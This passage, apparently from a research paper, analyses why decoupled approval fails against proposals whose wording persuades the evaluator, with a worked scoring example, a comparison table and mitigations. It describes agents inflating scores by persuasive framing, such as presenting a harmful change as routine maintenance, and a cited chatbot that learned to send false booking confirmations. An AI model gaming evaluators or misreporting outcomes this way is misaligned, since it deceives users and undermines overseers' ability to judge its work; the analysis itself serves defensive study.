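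Sampling the executed action a separately from the evaluated proposal k works when a distorts the feedback, because the update applies to k. It fails when the text of k itself distorts the feedback. For example, a proposal might describe a harmful change as routine maintenance, or include an argument that the evaluator finds convincing but shouldn't.

Let b(k) be the number of points that reading proposal k adds to its own score. With the distortion c_s′ from the action carried out, the average update becomes

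𝔼[(δ(s, k) + c_s′ + b(k)) · ∇θ log π(k | s)]

The c_s′ term still averages to zero. The b(k) term doesn't, because it depends on the same proposal as the gradient.

Suppose a plain proposal deserves a 7. A persuasive one deserves a 2, but its wording adds 6, so it gets an 8. If p is the probability of writing the persuasive proposal, the average update is

(2 + 6 − 7) · ∇θ p = +1 · ∇θ p

which makes it more probable. Without the effect of the wording, the factor would be 2 − 7 = −5. The following table compares this case with the edit to the scorer's settings. For decoupled approval, it assumes that the agent carries out each kind of proposal half the time.

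| Source of the extra 6 points | Average scores, scoring the action taken | Average scores, decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the bad proposal | Good 7, bad 8 | Good 10, bad 5 |
| Reading the bad proposal | Good 7, bad 8 | Good 7, bad 8 |

Decoupling fixes the first case but has no effect on the second. It partly protects against self-aggrandizing actions, because training discourages them as long as they are rare. But a persuasive proposal gets its 6 points every time someone reads it, so training favors it however rare it is at first. Scoring the proposal before the agent acts doesn't help, because the evaluator still has to read it.

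The loan experiment with the untrained decision-maker comes closest to a demonstration. Farquhar and colleagues call its scoring method conceptually related to decoupled approval, since a model outside the training supplies the result. The summary's tone influenced that model, and the same summary was scored. If the agent had written two summaries and the researchers had scored the one it didn't use, that summary's tone would have had the same effect.

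This limits what decoupling can do for chatbots, whose actions are mostly text for people to read. For example, Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to give a false ticket confirmation when a booking had failed. A user who couldn't see the failure would give that confirmation a high score even if the chatbot had sent a different reply, but an evaluator with access to the booking system's records would not.

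Using several evaluators can help if the same wording doesn't persuade all of them. In the example, the persuasive proposal averages 2 plus 6 times the share of evaluators it persuades, so it beats the plain one only if it persuades more than five in six. But a text that persuades one evaluator may well persuade nearly all of them if they are language models with similar blind spots, as in the panels that Hossain and colleagues studied.

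Developers can also limit what the evaluator reads. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an agent could explain an action before the evaluator scores it, but they warn that this makes hacks within a single step more likely. Leaving out the explanation gives the agent one less way to persuade the evaluator, but it also makes unfamiliar actions harder to judge. A stricter rule would limit proposals to the name of a tool and a few fixed settings, which would leave little room for an argument. But much of what people ask language models to write, such as essays, emails and long programs, can't be reduced to a few settings.
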